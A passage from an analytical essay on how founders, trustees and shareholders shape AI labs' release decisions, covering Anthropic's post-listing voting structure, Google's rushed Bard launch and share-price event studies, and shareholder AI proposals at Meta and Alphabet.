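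Shareholders who want more testing have just as little power. Even if a universal owner persuaded every other outside shareholder to support a delay, together they would not have the votes to force one.

### The founders and the trustees disagree

If the trustees want the three months of testing and the founders don't, the trustees can't order a delay. According to Popular AI, the prospectus denies them any authority over strategy or daily management, so they can only give advice and choose directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), republished from the Wall Street Journal, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the trust would presumably have to do this through the board. The September charter entitled the trust to advance notice of some events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which would at least give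 it time to talk to its directors.

It isn't clear that Anthropic's board would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate for the company to defer to the board on this. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, by comparison, has a written right to halt such a release.

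If the board does take up the question and every director sides with whoever elected them, the trust's directors win by four votes to three. But when Anthropic filed its prospectus, one of the trust's seats had been empty since May, so the vote would have been tied three to three. Under the September charter the chief executive normally broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided the matter for the founders. If that rule survived the listing, the trust would still lose such a vote whenever one of its seats was vacant.

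The trustees could fill the seat, but if it was the designated one, the nominating committee could reject their candidate and let the employees decide. The trustees could also replace a director whose vote they disagreed with, with the same risk if that director held the designated seat. These steps take time, whereas Anthropic can release a finished model in a day. In 2023 Roberto Tallarita doubted that even a safety-minded board could act in time against an out-of-control AI system, and trustees who first have to change the board would take even longer.

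No one knows how the employees would vote. OpenAI's staff had no vote in November 2023, but their threat to leave did more than anything else to bring Altman back. Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in some disputes, which may be better than leaving them to threaten a mass resignation. Their votes don't entitle them to profits, but many of them also own ordinary shares, which gives them the interest in profits that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned about. Employees who joined because they were worried about AI might still side with the trustees, particularly if the trustees could describe a specific danger.

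The founders might instead want to hold back a model that the trustees and their directors considered safe enough. Four directors could then outvote the founders and dismiss the chief executive, and the founders' share would not let them elect a majority to reverse the decision. The founders could still resign and take staff with them, a risk that OpenAI's directors underestimated.

The trustees' backgrounds make that version plausible. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted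 that the founders helped select the first trustees.

### Fewer than three founders remain

Class F lasts until its holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If four of the seven founders leave, two of the remaining three can decide how 50.1% of the votes are cast, though they might own very little of Anthropic by then. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how those votes are cast.

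If a fifth founder leaves and nobody takes their place, Class F ends 90 days later. Class A holders then have the whole general vote and can presumably elect three directors, while the trust still elects four. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic from then on, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* presents the arrangement as a plan for long after the company's leaders depart.

Shareholders would still be stronger than before. In the case of the delayed model, three directors who owed their seats to impatient funds would need only one of the trust's four directors to join them, and in the meantime they could question managers and see internal reports. If shareholders wanted more testing, they could elect three cautious directors, who would be equally useful to the trust.

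The 2023 supermajority override would matter most after Class F ends. While Class F exists, outside investors cannot carry a company-wide vote without its holders, so the founders protect the trust from investors as well as competing with it for control. Once Class F ends, investors could use the override on their own if it survived in the trust agreement, just when the trust was supposed to take over. An 85% threshold would still be hard to reach, since holders of 15% of the votes could block the override by not voting.

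### Ben & Jerry's and the risk of stubborn directors

Fried and Reiter draw a comparison with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors cost Unilever billions when they refused to renew an Israeli firm's licence. The comparison fits OpenAI's 2023 board better than the Anthropic trust. Anthropic's trustees can't announce a policy themselves, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's could, and the directors the trustees choose must, like all directors of a PBC, take shareholders' financial interests into account. The designated seat is a further check. A trust that wanted to stop Anthropic from selling in some country would have to find directors who agreed, keep its majority and then get managers to carry out the policy.

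Unilever also had a remedy that Anthropic's shareholders lack. Because it owned the business, it could bypass the directors by arranging for the Israeli firm to keep selling the ice cream. No outside shareholder of Anthropic has that kind of control over the models. A cloud company could withhold computing power once its contracts allowed, but that would hurt its own customer and a large investment.

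Fried and Reiter relied on a "kill switch" to deter overreach by the trustees. This is the stockholders' power to remove them, and investors were supposed to hold it. If the founders and employees hold it now, the trustees have to worry less about upsetting shareholders and more about upsetting the people they are meant to supervise. An investor worried about another Ben & Jerry's must hope the founders share the concern. Someone worried about a reckless founder can no longer look to investors for help, because they can't outvote Class F.

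### Protection from the market or a transfer of power

In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people familiar with the matter who described the founders' extra votes as a way to insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic's leaders would have such votes for the first time. Supporters can point out that the company was about to gain many new shareholders, who could sell on any trading day and had not promised to put safety first. The Irish Times expected Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking them for patience. Without Class F, a bidder who planned to cut back on testing could have bought enough shares to elect three directors, and perhaps enough to make the trust's override possible.

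The objection is that the trust already protected the board's majority. Class F gave the founders, instead of the trustees, control over the other three seats and the general vote. Popular AI notes that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns but also concentrates authority in a small group. Anthropic could have given the trust those powers too, or made the founders' share lapse after a fixed number of years, as some companies with dual-class shares do.

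Both descriptions are accurate about investors' formal power. Investors lost most of it in the listing, mostly to the founders. Whether this makes a delay more likely depends on the founders, and the prospectus offers mixed evidence about them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety to sound like a normal company. If so, investors influenced how Anthropic described its safety policy even though they had not yet bought shares in the offering and had no prospect of outvoting the founders.

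Buyers of the shares knew their votes would not decide anything, and they may not have minded much. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies that listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders can most easily insist on extra votes when investors are already eager to buy, so this doesn't show that weak shareholders make a company more valuable.

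## Google's share price and the speed of its AI launches

Anthropic's shares have traded for too short a time to show how a stock market affects a lab. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was already listed when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a few months Google went from holding back its chatbots to rushing them out. If a daily share price makes a lab rush, the effect should be visible in Google's launches from that period.

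### From ChatGPT to Bard

Google had powerful language models before ChatGPT but had mostly kept them inside the company. In December 2022, its managers declared a "code red". Chief executive Sundar Pichai moved teams onto new AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*, which cites the New York Times. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together control a majority of Alphabet's votes, returned for meetings on AI strategy. The Decoder reported that Google planned to add generative AI within months to every service with more than a billion users.

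The best evidence of how the push for faster launches affected safety work comes from a Bloomberg investigation, republished by Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers and saw internal documents. Google scored new products on their readiness for release. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the team responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise on some scores to speed up launches. Child safety still required 100%, but 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

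Staff then tested Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT. One found that Bard's instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another that its scuba diving advice could kill someone. In February an employee wrote "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed. In March, according to Bloomberg's sources, Gennai overruled members of her team who had concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Google released it to the public shortly afterwards as an "experiment".

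Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards. Google said responsible AI was still a top priority, and some employees thought Bard was safer than its competitors. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk to Bloomberg. But in Gennai's account, too, senior leaders went ahead after reading a list of risks, so the two accounts differ mostly on who made the decision, and neither mentions shareholders.

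### An event study of the Bard demonstration

Google announced Bard on Monday 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters pointed out the mistake that Wednesday, the same day as a Google event that "failed to dazzle". Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value, according to Coulter and Bensinger's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*.

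Shares also fall on days when nothing has happened to the company, because the whole market falls. Economists use an event study to separate the two. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) describes the method as comparing a share's actual return with the return expected under normal market conditions. In the simplest version,

expected return = a + b × market return.

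Here a is the share's typical return on a day when the market doesn't move, and b is how strongly the share follows the market. Researchers estimate both from earlier trading days. They then subtract the expected return from the actual return and attribute the difference, called the abnormal return, to the event.

Alphabet closed at $107.64 on the Tuesday and $99.37 on the Wednesday, according to IOL's *Google’s parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023). The actual return was therefore

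(99.37 − 107.64) / 107.64 = −7.7%.

If a is zero, b is 1.1 and the market fell 1% that day (round numbers, for illustration), the expected return is −1.1% and the abnormal return is −6.6%, or about $86 billion of the $100 billion. Other reasonable numbers give a similar result. With a b of 1.1, the market would have had to fall 7% to explain the whole drop. iTnews Asia's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's Bard makes mistake in ad* reported that Microsoft's shares rose about 3% that day before losing some of the gain.

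So investors did punish Google for something that week, but the calculation can't separate the effects of the telescope error, the dull event, and Microsoft's demonstration of a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before. The difference matters for safety, because investors who were upset by the error should have wanted more testing, while those who thought Google was losing to Microsoft should have wanted more speed. Coulter and Bensinger mention both the error and the fear of Microsoft, and a manager couldn't have told from the share price how much each had mattered to investors.

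The fall in the share price can't have caused the code red or Gennai's remarks about lower scores, which came two months earlier. It might have affected the decision to open Bard in March, but Pichai had already promised on 2 February to release language models "in the coming weeks and months", according to the transcript of Alphabet's *2022 Q4 Earnings Call* (2023). Alphabet's shares had also lost 40% of their value during 2022, which may have made managers anxious to please investors. But nearly all of 2022 came before ChatGPT, and Google kept its chatbots back through most of the 2022 decline.

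### Shareholders or search users

On the February call, six days before Google's share price fell, none of the analysts from banks and research firms asked the company to hurry. Morgan Stanley's analyst asked what AI would cost, and Goldman Sachs's asked whether it would disrupt Google's existing products. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how Google could launch AI products without "sacrificing quality or trust". It was Pichai who talked about being bold and improving products in public. Large shareholders can also speak to managers in private, so the call doesn't prove that nobody was pushing Google to move faster.

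But it's hard to see what shareholders could have threatened. They couldn't outvote the founders, and Alphabet didn't need their money. In 2022 it generated $60 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after paying for buildings and equipment, and spent $59 billion buying back its own shares. Tarn, the invented lab waiting for its next funding round, was in a far weaker position.

Google had a more direct reason to rush. Search and related advertising brought in $42.6 billion of Alphabet's $76 billion revenue in the last quarter of 2022, and someone who takes a question to ChatGPT doesn't see Google's advertisements. In internal documents shown at a trial over remedies for Google's search monopoly, executives worried that AI apps would reduce its share of searches and looked for new ways to steer people to Google, MLex reported. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in September 2025 that chatbots weren't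 close to replacing search but "may yet prove to be game changers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025).

That conclusion helped Google avoid a break-up, so its lawyers had strong reason to play up the threat. The company's internal documents are harder to dismiss, but they don't show why managers approved any particular launch.

Google's fear of losing users and its fear of shareholders are partly the same thing, because fewer searches would eventually lower its profits and share price. Comparing Google with a company that has no public shareholders can help separate the two. OpenAI, which was not publicly traded, did something similar in December 2025, when Sam Altman declared his own code red because Google's Gemini models were catching up (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). The comparison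 is imperfect because OpenAI did have private investors and needed their money more than Google needed anyone's. Still, Google would probably have rushed Bard out even if its shareholders had been very patient, because the threat to search was real and its founders had as much to lose as anyone.

### Mistakes that investors could see

Google continued to make public mistakes. In February 2024, it stopped Gemini from generating images of people after the model produced historically inaccurate pictures, including Nazi-era German soldiers of various races. In May 2024, its new AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results, included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks, and Google restricted which kinds of questions triggered them.

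The image episode is hard to analyze with an event study. Google paused the feature on a Thursday, but Alphabet's shares did not fall sharply until the following Monday, when they dropped more than 4%. Measuring only Thursday's price change would miss that drop, and including Monday's might mix in the effects of other news.

Anyone with a phone could check these errors, and pictures of them spread within hours. Investors are much less likely to notice when a lab skips a dangerous-capability test or never publishes the results.

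### Late safety reports for Gemini

In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) called this an apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. Google published a six-page card in April, but the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston called its safety information "meager", Fortune reported. Thomas Woodside, another critic, pointed out that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February (Dataconomy, 2025).

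Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It said a fuller technical report would come with the final version of the model, and a longer document appeared in late June. This defence depends on not counting a preview as a release, although the public could already use it. In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay, according to Fortune (2025).

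The late report fits the idea that Google was in a hurry, but it is little evidence of who was hurrying it. Critics made similar complaints about Meta, which is publicly traded, and OpenAI, which isn't.

It is also hard to tell from Alphabet's share price whether investors reacted to the missing document. Nolan and Kahn's article came out on 9 April 2025, when American shares rose by more than 9% because President Trump had paused many of his new tariffs. On such a day, an error of just 0.1 in the estimate of b changes Alphabet's expected return by almost a percentage point, which could easily hide any reaction.

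Google has since published at least some model cards on time, though a punctual card can still lack detail. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as last updated on 21 July 2026, the day Google unveiled the model, so it can't have been late. The card for the much more powerful Gemini 4 Argon is dated about two weeks after launch, but that may be the date of a revision. Google DeepMind also revised its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for identifying and managing severe risks, three times between May 2024 and April 2026.

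### Studies of many launches

Researchers can better isolate a launch's effect on share prices by averaging over many launches, since unrelated news tends to cancel out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of frontier models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It compares shares that tend to move strongly with AI (those with a high "AI beta") to shares that don't. After adjusting for the market, the high-beta shares did better by about 1.1 percentage points between the day before a release and the day after. For 36 releases from other developers, the difference was only about 0.3 points.

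Investors therefore seem to treat a frontier launch as good news for AI-exposed companies in general. This doesn't mean the launching company gains, let alone that it would have gained more by launching sooner.

The measured effect of a release can also depend on which days are counted. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and adoption figures had circulated, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The reaction to Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, was immediate. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) counts returns from 15 days before each release, which should capture the effect of leaks but also captures more unrelated news.

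In the study of R1 and Kimi K3, the most affected labs were those that competed directly with the new models and had no other equally strong business. Alibaba and Tencent, which have AI labs and many other businesses, suffered no significant losses after the release. By that logic, a rival's launch should affect Alphabet, which has search and cloud businesses, less than it affects Anthropic.

Researchers would have to compare carefully tested launches with hurried ones to find out whether investors value safety, but outsiders seldom know how carefully a company tested a product before launch.

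### Delays and spending in 2026

Google's clearest recent delay was unrelated to safety. Pichai had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* cited a Bloomberg report of 16 July that the model was months behind schedule because Google was still trying to improve its abilities, especially in coding. Alphabet's shares closed down 4.4% at $354.64, according to CFi.CN's *Gemini 3.5 Pro发布推迟数月 Alphabet股价大跌4.5%* (2026). With the same b of 1.1, the market would have had to fall 4% to explain that drop.

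A delay for safety tests might hurt a company's share price less than a delay in building the model, because a lab that is holding back a finished model has shown that it can build one. But it might hurt just as much if investors suspect that safety is an excuse or care only about the launch date. We can't tell which is true from the Gemini case. The delays to OpenAI and Anthropic models over security concerns in June and July would have been a better test, but neither company was publicly listed at the time.

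On the earnings call of 22 July, analysts asked about the speed of Google's AI releases. Anmuth, who had asked about quality and trust in 2023, remarked that Google perhaps didn't release models as often as the other leading labs. Ross Sandler of Barclays asked how Google could "speed up the cadence" of Gemini releases, according to AllMind's transcript of the call. Pichai replied that Google would pick up the pace and planned to release models "almost at a monthly cadence". *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race* (Sophia and Cai) described him as unusually defensive.

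This is better evidence of investor pressure than anything from 2023, because people whose clients own the shares asked for faster releases and the chief executive promised them. It isn't evidence that Google did less testing, though. Google also had its own reasons to speed up. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that one DeepMind employee described the company as "behind" and another said it had neglected coding agents while it raced to defend search from ChatGPT.

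The market's own reactions in 2026 are hard to turn into advice for a manager.

| News | Alphabet's shares | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Pro is months late (16 July) | Down 4.4% | Rivals had just released better models |
| Earnings call (22 July) | Down more than 3% after hours | Google raised its spending plans |
| Launch of Gemini 4 Argon (about 1 October) | Slipped while technology shares rose | Investors already expected the model |

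Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings* identified spending as the likely cause of the after-hours fall in Alphabet's shares in July. Moadel's *Alphabet Slips After Gemini 4 Argon Launch as Tech Sector Rises* (2026) and wallstreetONLINE's *Alphabet* (2026) both found that the launch of Gemini 4 Argon did not lift the shares. Prices respond to surprises, and Pichai had been praising the model since July. A late launch can therefore lower a lab's share price even if an on-time launch doesn't raise it.

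Alphabet also has more reason to listen to investors than it did in 2023. Its free cash flow has turned negative, and it expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said its debt rose from about $16 billion to about $100 billion in a year. Alphabet also announced plans to sell about $85 billion of shares, some of them to Berkshire Hathaway, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Ashkenazi said in July that the company didn't plan to raise more money from shareholders, apart from a smaller programme connected with employees' shares.

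These investors want Gemini models released sooner, which leaves less time for testing. But many also want Alphabet to spend less on computing power, which would slow the development of the next model.

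## Shareholder votes on AI at Meta and Alphabet

Investors can put requests to a vote at the annual meetings of Alphabet and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which also trains its own large AI models. These votes are a good record of what shareholders have publicly asked for, but a weaker measure of their power, because the founders of both companies can defeat any proposal they dislike.

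### How the founders hold a majority

Each of Meta's Class A shares has one vote and each of its Class B shares has ten. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 2,196 million Class A shares and 342.4 million Class B shares, so the total number of votes is

2,196 million + (10 × 342.4 million) = 5,620 million.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls 341.8 million of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. They make up only about 13.5% of all Meta's shares but give him 60.8% of the votes. A founder with ten-vote shares needs just over one eleventh of a company's shares to outvote everyone else when the others hold one-vote shares. Zuckerberg could therefore sell almost a third of his stake and keep his majority, as long as the buyers received ordinary one-vote shares.

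Alphabet also has Class C shares, which carry no votes. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin has 25.3%, or 52.7% together. The Class B shares that carry those votes are about 6.2% of all Alphabet's shares. The founders' full stake is probably larger, because the ownership table leaves out Class C. A shareholder proposal published by ICCR, a coalition of faith-based and other investors, puts their stake at less than 12% of the value of Alphabet's stock.

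Alphabet pays its employees in Class C shares, so it can issue more of them every year without weakening the founders' control. But Page and Brin need each other. If they disagreed about a proposal, other shareholders would decide it, whereas Zuckerberg can win alone. (Anthropic's founders have a similar majority through a single share that carries no claim on profits.)

### Working out how other shareholders voted

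Neither company publishes its results by class of share, but there is a simple way to estimate how everyone else voted. If a founder casts a fraction f of the votes, all of them against a proposal, and the proposal gets a fraction v of the total, its support among other shareholders is

v / (1 − f).

If a company's founder holds 61% of the votes and opposes a proposal, a 10% result means that about 26% of the other votes supported it.

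For Meta this estimate is too low, because many ordinary shareholders don't vote. In May 2026 shareholders considered a proposal for a report on how Meta obtains and uses data for AI. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 504 million votes in favour out of 4,969 million, counting abstentions. Zuckerberg had 3,419 million votes, which was 69% of those cast. Support among the others was therefore

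504 / (4,969 − 3,419) = 32.5%.

*Meta AGM Results* gives 32.9%, apparently because it leaves out abstentions. Both figures depend on the assumption that Zuckerberg followed the board's recommendation. The Illinois state treasurer and a Schroders fund asked Meta to publish results for each class of shares, which would make this assumption unnecessary. About 64% of the other shareholders supported the request, but the board replied that companies with several classes of shares don't commonly do this.

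Alphabet's results are harder to interpret because Page and Brin own only 89% of the Class B shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) assumes that every Class B vote went against a similar data proposal and estimates that 37.6% of the remaining votes supported it. Excluding only the two founders' votes puts support at about 31%.

### What shareholders asked for

In 2024 a group of investors and campaigners asked Meta for an annual report on misinformation that people create or spread with generative AI. The report would cover the risks to the company and to "public welfare", and Meta's plans to address them (Fortune, 2024). The proposal got 16.7% of all votes, according to *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation at Meta* by PRI, an international network of investors. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet*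 (2024) puts its support among independent shareholders at 56.3%, compared with 45.7% for a similar proposal at Alphabet. Open MIC campaigns on technology and helped file the Meta proposal, but its figure is consistent with PRI's total.

By 2025 shareholders were also voting on the data that companies use to build AI. A request for an annual report on improper use of data got 9.9% of all votes at Meta, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta*, and 12.3% at Alphabet. The next table covers the main AI proposals of 2026. The last column is an estimate of support among shareholders other than the founders, with a range for Alphabet because its other Class B votes are uncertain.

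| Company and proposer | Request | Board's reply | All votes | Other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: National Legal and Policy Center | Annual report on improper use of data in AI | Privacy reviews and existing disclosures are enough | 10.1% | 33% |
| Meta: Mercy Investment Services | Assessment of how chatbot conversations are used to target advertising | Meta already explains this and gives users controls | 6.6% | 21% |
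| Alphabet: National Legal and Policy Center | Annual report on improper use of data in AI | Existing data rules and safety tests are enough | 12.2% | 31–38% |
| Alphabet: Vancity Investment Management | Outside assessment of ways to reduce AI misinformation | Model testing and existing policies address it | 9.3% | 23–29% |
| Alphabet: pension plan of the United Church of Canada | Written duty for the audit committee to oversee AI | The whole board already oversees AI | 3.7% | 9–11% |

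The National Legal and Policy Center is a conservative advocacy group, Mercy is a Catholic investor, and Vancity manages money for socially minded clients, so concern about AI comes from more than one political camp. The proposers mostly argued that poor practices could cost the company money. Vancity, for example, listed lawsuits over false statements by Google's AI. It also warned that people could become unable to tell what is true. A shareholder might reasonably care about that harm to others, even though it might never lower Alphabet's profits.

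Shareholders made 20 proposals at the two companies in 2026, but none were for tests of dangerous capabilities, a delay to a model or limits on what the company would release. The votes therefore can't show whether shareholders would support a costly safety decision. A report on data would cost less, but most of the other shareholders voted against it.

The church pension plan's proposal was the closest to the governance of frontier AI, and it got the least support in the table. The plan complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties in October 2025. Alphabet replied that a new Risk and Compliance Committee, created the same month, could deal with AI "as needed". This version of the proposal can't have caused the October changes, because it mentions them as part of the problem, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal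 may have influenced the company before the vote.

Support for action on AI misinformation at Alphabet fell from 45.7% of independent shareholders in 2024 to at most 29% in 2026. The two requests differed in that Vancity wanted a third party to do the assessment. Some shareholders may also have thought Alphabet was already doing enough. Its board pointed to more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to make its AI produce harmful content, and to an annual report on responsible AI.

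### Companies without a controlling founder

No founder controls a majority of the votes at Microsoft, Amazon or Apple, so a popular AI proposal could pass there. Open MIC called a misinformation proposal at Microsoft in late 2023 a success, although it got only about a fifth of the votes. One of the best results at these companies came in February 2024, when 37.5% of votes at Apple supported a union federation's request for a report on the company's use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The data proposals at Meta and Alphabet got a similar share of the votes from shareholders other than the founders.

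Among the AI proposals with an estimate of outside support, only Meta's 2024 misinformation proposal had a majority of outside votes. The others would have failed even if the founders had not voted. However, some funds may find it easier to support a proposal that is certain to fail, and campaigners may put less effort into a vote they can't win.

Founder control matters more for what happens after a vote. The board can legally ignore shareholder proposals like these even if a majority supports them. Apple's shareholders could then vote out the directors, but Meta's outside shareholders can't. John Elkann, a Meta director, got only 44.6% of the votes not controlled by insiders in 2026, according to *Meta AGM Results*, and kept his seat. The low vote may have had more to do with his attendance at meetings than with AI, but his reelection shows that Meta's directors need only Zuckerberg's support.

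### Spending and open release at Meta

Meta's investors have objected much more strongly to the cost of AI than to its dangers. In 2025 Zuckerberg set up a group called Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired researchers on very large pay packages. That October, Meta lost $214 billion in market value after investors became alarmed about its AI spending, according to a proposal in its 2026 proxy statement. Zuckerberg's own stake would have lost about $29 billion. He continued with his AI plans, and at the 2026 meeting, where outside investors' proposals all failed, he described AI opportunities ranging from advertising to personal agents, Barchart (2026) reported.

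The proposal that cited the $214 billion loss came from NorthStar, an asset manager, and asked Meta to give every share one vote within about seven years. About 85% of the other shareholders supported it. If they had controlled Meta in 2025, they might have made it spend less on computing power, which would have slowed its development of new models. But they wouldn't necessarily have made it test those models more carefully, since testing also costs money.

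Meta's shareholders also could not easily threaten to withhold funds. Meta made an operating profit of $83 billion in 2025, so it depended on new investors far less than OpenAI or Anthropic did.

Zuckerberg has also been free to decide whether Meta releases its models openly. Meta let anyone download the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its Llama models. This helps outside researchers, but a company can't recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a defence of open release, but a year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

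That change could make Meta safer, and it could also help Meta keep valuable technology from its competitors. Shareholders had no vote on either policy, and no shareholder used a proposal at the 2026 meeting to ask for one. The National Legal and Policy Center mentioned in its data proposal that Meta's main models were "somewhat open source", but only as background.

### Whether insulated founders are more careful

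Both boards say founder control lets them think about the long term. Alphabet's board wrote that its share structure "insulates us from short-term pressures" and allows managers to take "calculated risks", giving AI as an example. If Alphabet delayed a dangerous model by six months and its shares fell by a tenth as a result, Page and Brin could wait, and no group of other shareholders could replace the board.

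The objection is that nobody could stop them from taking a bad risk either. NorthStar's proposal lists Meta's privacy fines and quotes a rebuke from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. In April 2025 the board criticised Meta for changing its moderation policies "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Those policies covered social media, not frontier AI, but the parallel is fairly close because a company can also hastily relax its rules for testing or releasing models.

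Founders who hold a majority of votes still respond to investors. In October 2022, Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, published a letter asking the company to cut jobs and limit its spending on virtual reality. About two weeks later, Meta announced that it was laying off about 11,000 people. Falling profits gave Zuckerberg his own reasons to cut jobs, so the letter may have had little effect. Pichai responded more directly in July 2026, when he promised to release Gemini models more often after analysts had questioned Google's pace. He did so even though Page and Brin hold a majority of votes, so founder control insulates managers from investors less than the boards suggest.

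### Research on dual-class companies

Meta's board says "various studies" show that unequal voting doesn't hinder performance, but its reply doesn't name them. The research is less favourable. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) compared American companies by the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the profits. Where the gap was wider, chief executives earned more, companies made more acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth, and investment in buildings and equipment added less to the company's value. At Meta the gap is about 47 percentage points.

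Other research suggests that the effects depend on a company's age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* that investors value companies with unequal votes more highly than similar companies with equal votes when they first list, but that this advantage later fades. Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with several share classes did well after listing covers only their first three years. Google listed in 2004 and Meta in 2012, so the more favourable results are weak evidence about either company now.

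These studies measure whether founder control is good for shareholders, not whether it is good for safety. In such a study, a founder who spent $5 billion on testing that prevented harm to the public, but not to the company, would look as wasteful as one who spent it on a pointless acquisition. The findings do support investors' worries about Meta's spending on data centres, since investment is one of the things that seemed to go worse under insulated managers.

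### New rules on shareholder proposals

Small shareholders can usually get a proposal onto the ballot under a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. A company that wants to leave out a proposal must give the SEC its reasons, and in the past the SEC's staff normally said whether they agreed. In February 2025 the staff issued guidance that made it easier to exclude proposals about social issues with little connection to the company's own business. That November, the SEC announced that its staff would stop giving their view on most exclusions until the end of September 2026. Companies could rely on their own legal judgement, and a shareholder who disagreed would probably have to sue.

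AI proposals still reached Alphabet's ballot after these changes. The company had ten shareholder proposals in 2026, down from thirteen a year earlier, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* counts four that were explicitly about AI. The fourth, which isn't in the table above, asked about AI development's water use and got 1.5% of the vote. But a ballot doesn't show which proposals a company excluded, or which ones shareholders decided weren't worth submitting. Proposals that ask a company to stop or delay something may be especially easy to exclude, because companies can leave out requests that interfere with ordinary business decisions.

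An older part of the rule may do more to limit AI proposals in 2027. A company can exclude a proposal if shareholders have voted on much the same subject within the past five years and support in the latest vote was below a minimum. The minimum is 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three or more. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that the data proposal will qualify again, but it applies the 15% minimum only after three votes rather than two. Shareholders at both companies voted on the proposal in 2025 and 2026, and it got less than 15% each time, so under these thresholds either company could now exclude it.

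Founders' votes count toward these minimums. At 2026 turnout, a proposal opposed by Zuckerberg would need support from about 48% of Meta's other shareholders to reach 15%, and about 81% to reach 25%. At Apple or Microsoft, support from 15% of all voting shareholders would be enough to bring the same proposal back after two votes.

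## Bargaining power when investors compete to get in

Shareholders of a listed company can put their requests to a vote, but investors in a private lab usually have to secure what they want before they invest. Their influence therefore depends on how much the lab needs their money. In an oversubscribed round, investors offer more money than the lab will take, and the lab can make demands of its own.

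### OpenAI's list of rivals

The investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 made their money conditional on a restructuring. Hu, Tong and Cai (2024), in *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*, reported that OpenAI also asked them not to fund five companies. Three were rival labs: Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. The others were the search companies Perplexity and Glean. A person with knowledge of the deal told the Financial Times, as quoted by OODA Loop, that OpenAI could ask for this "because the round was so oversubscribed".

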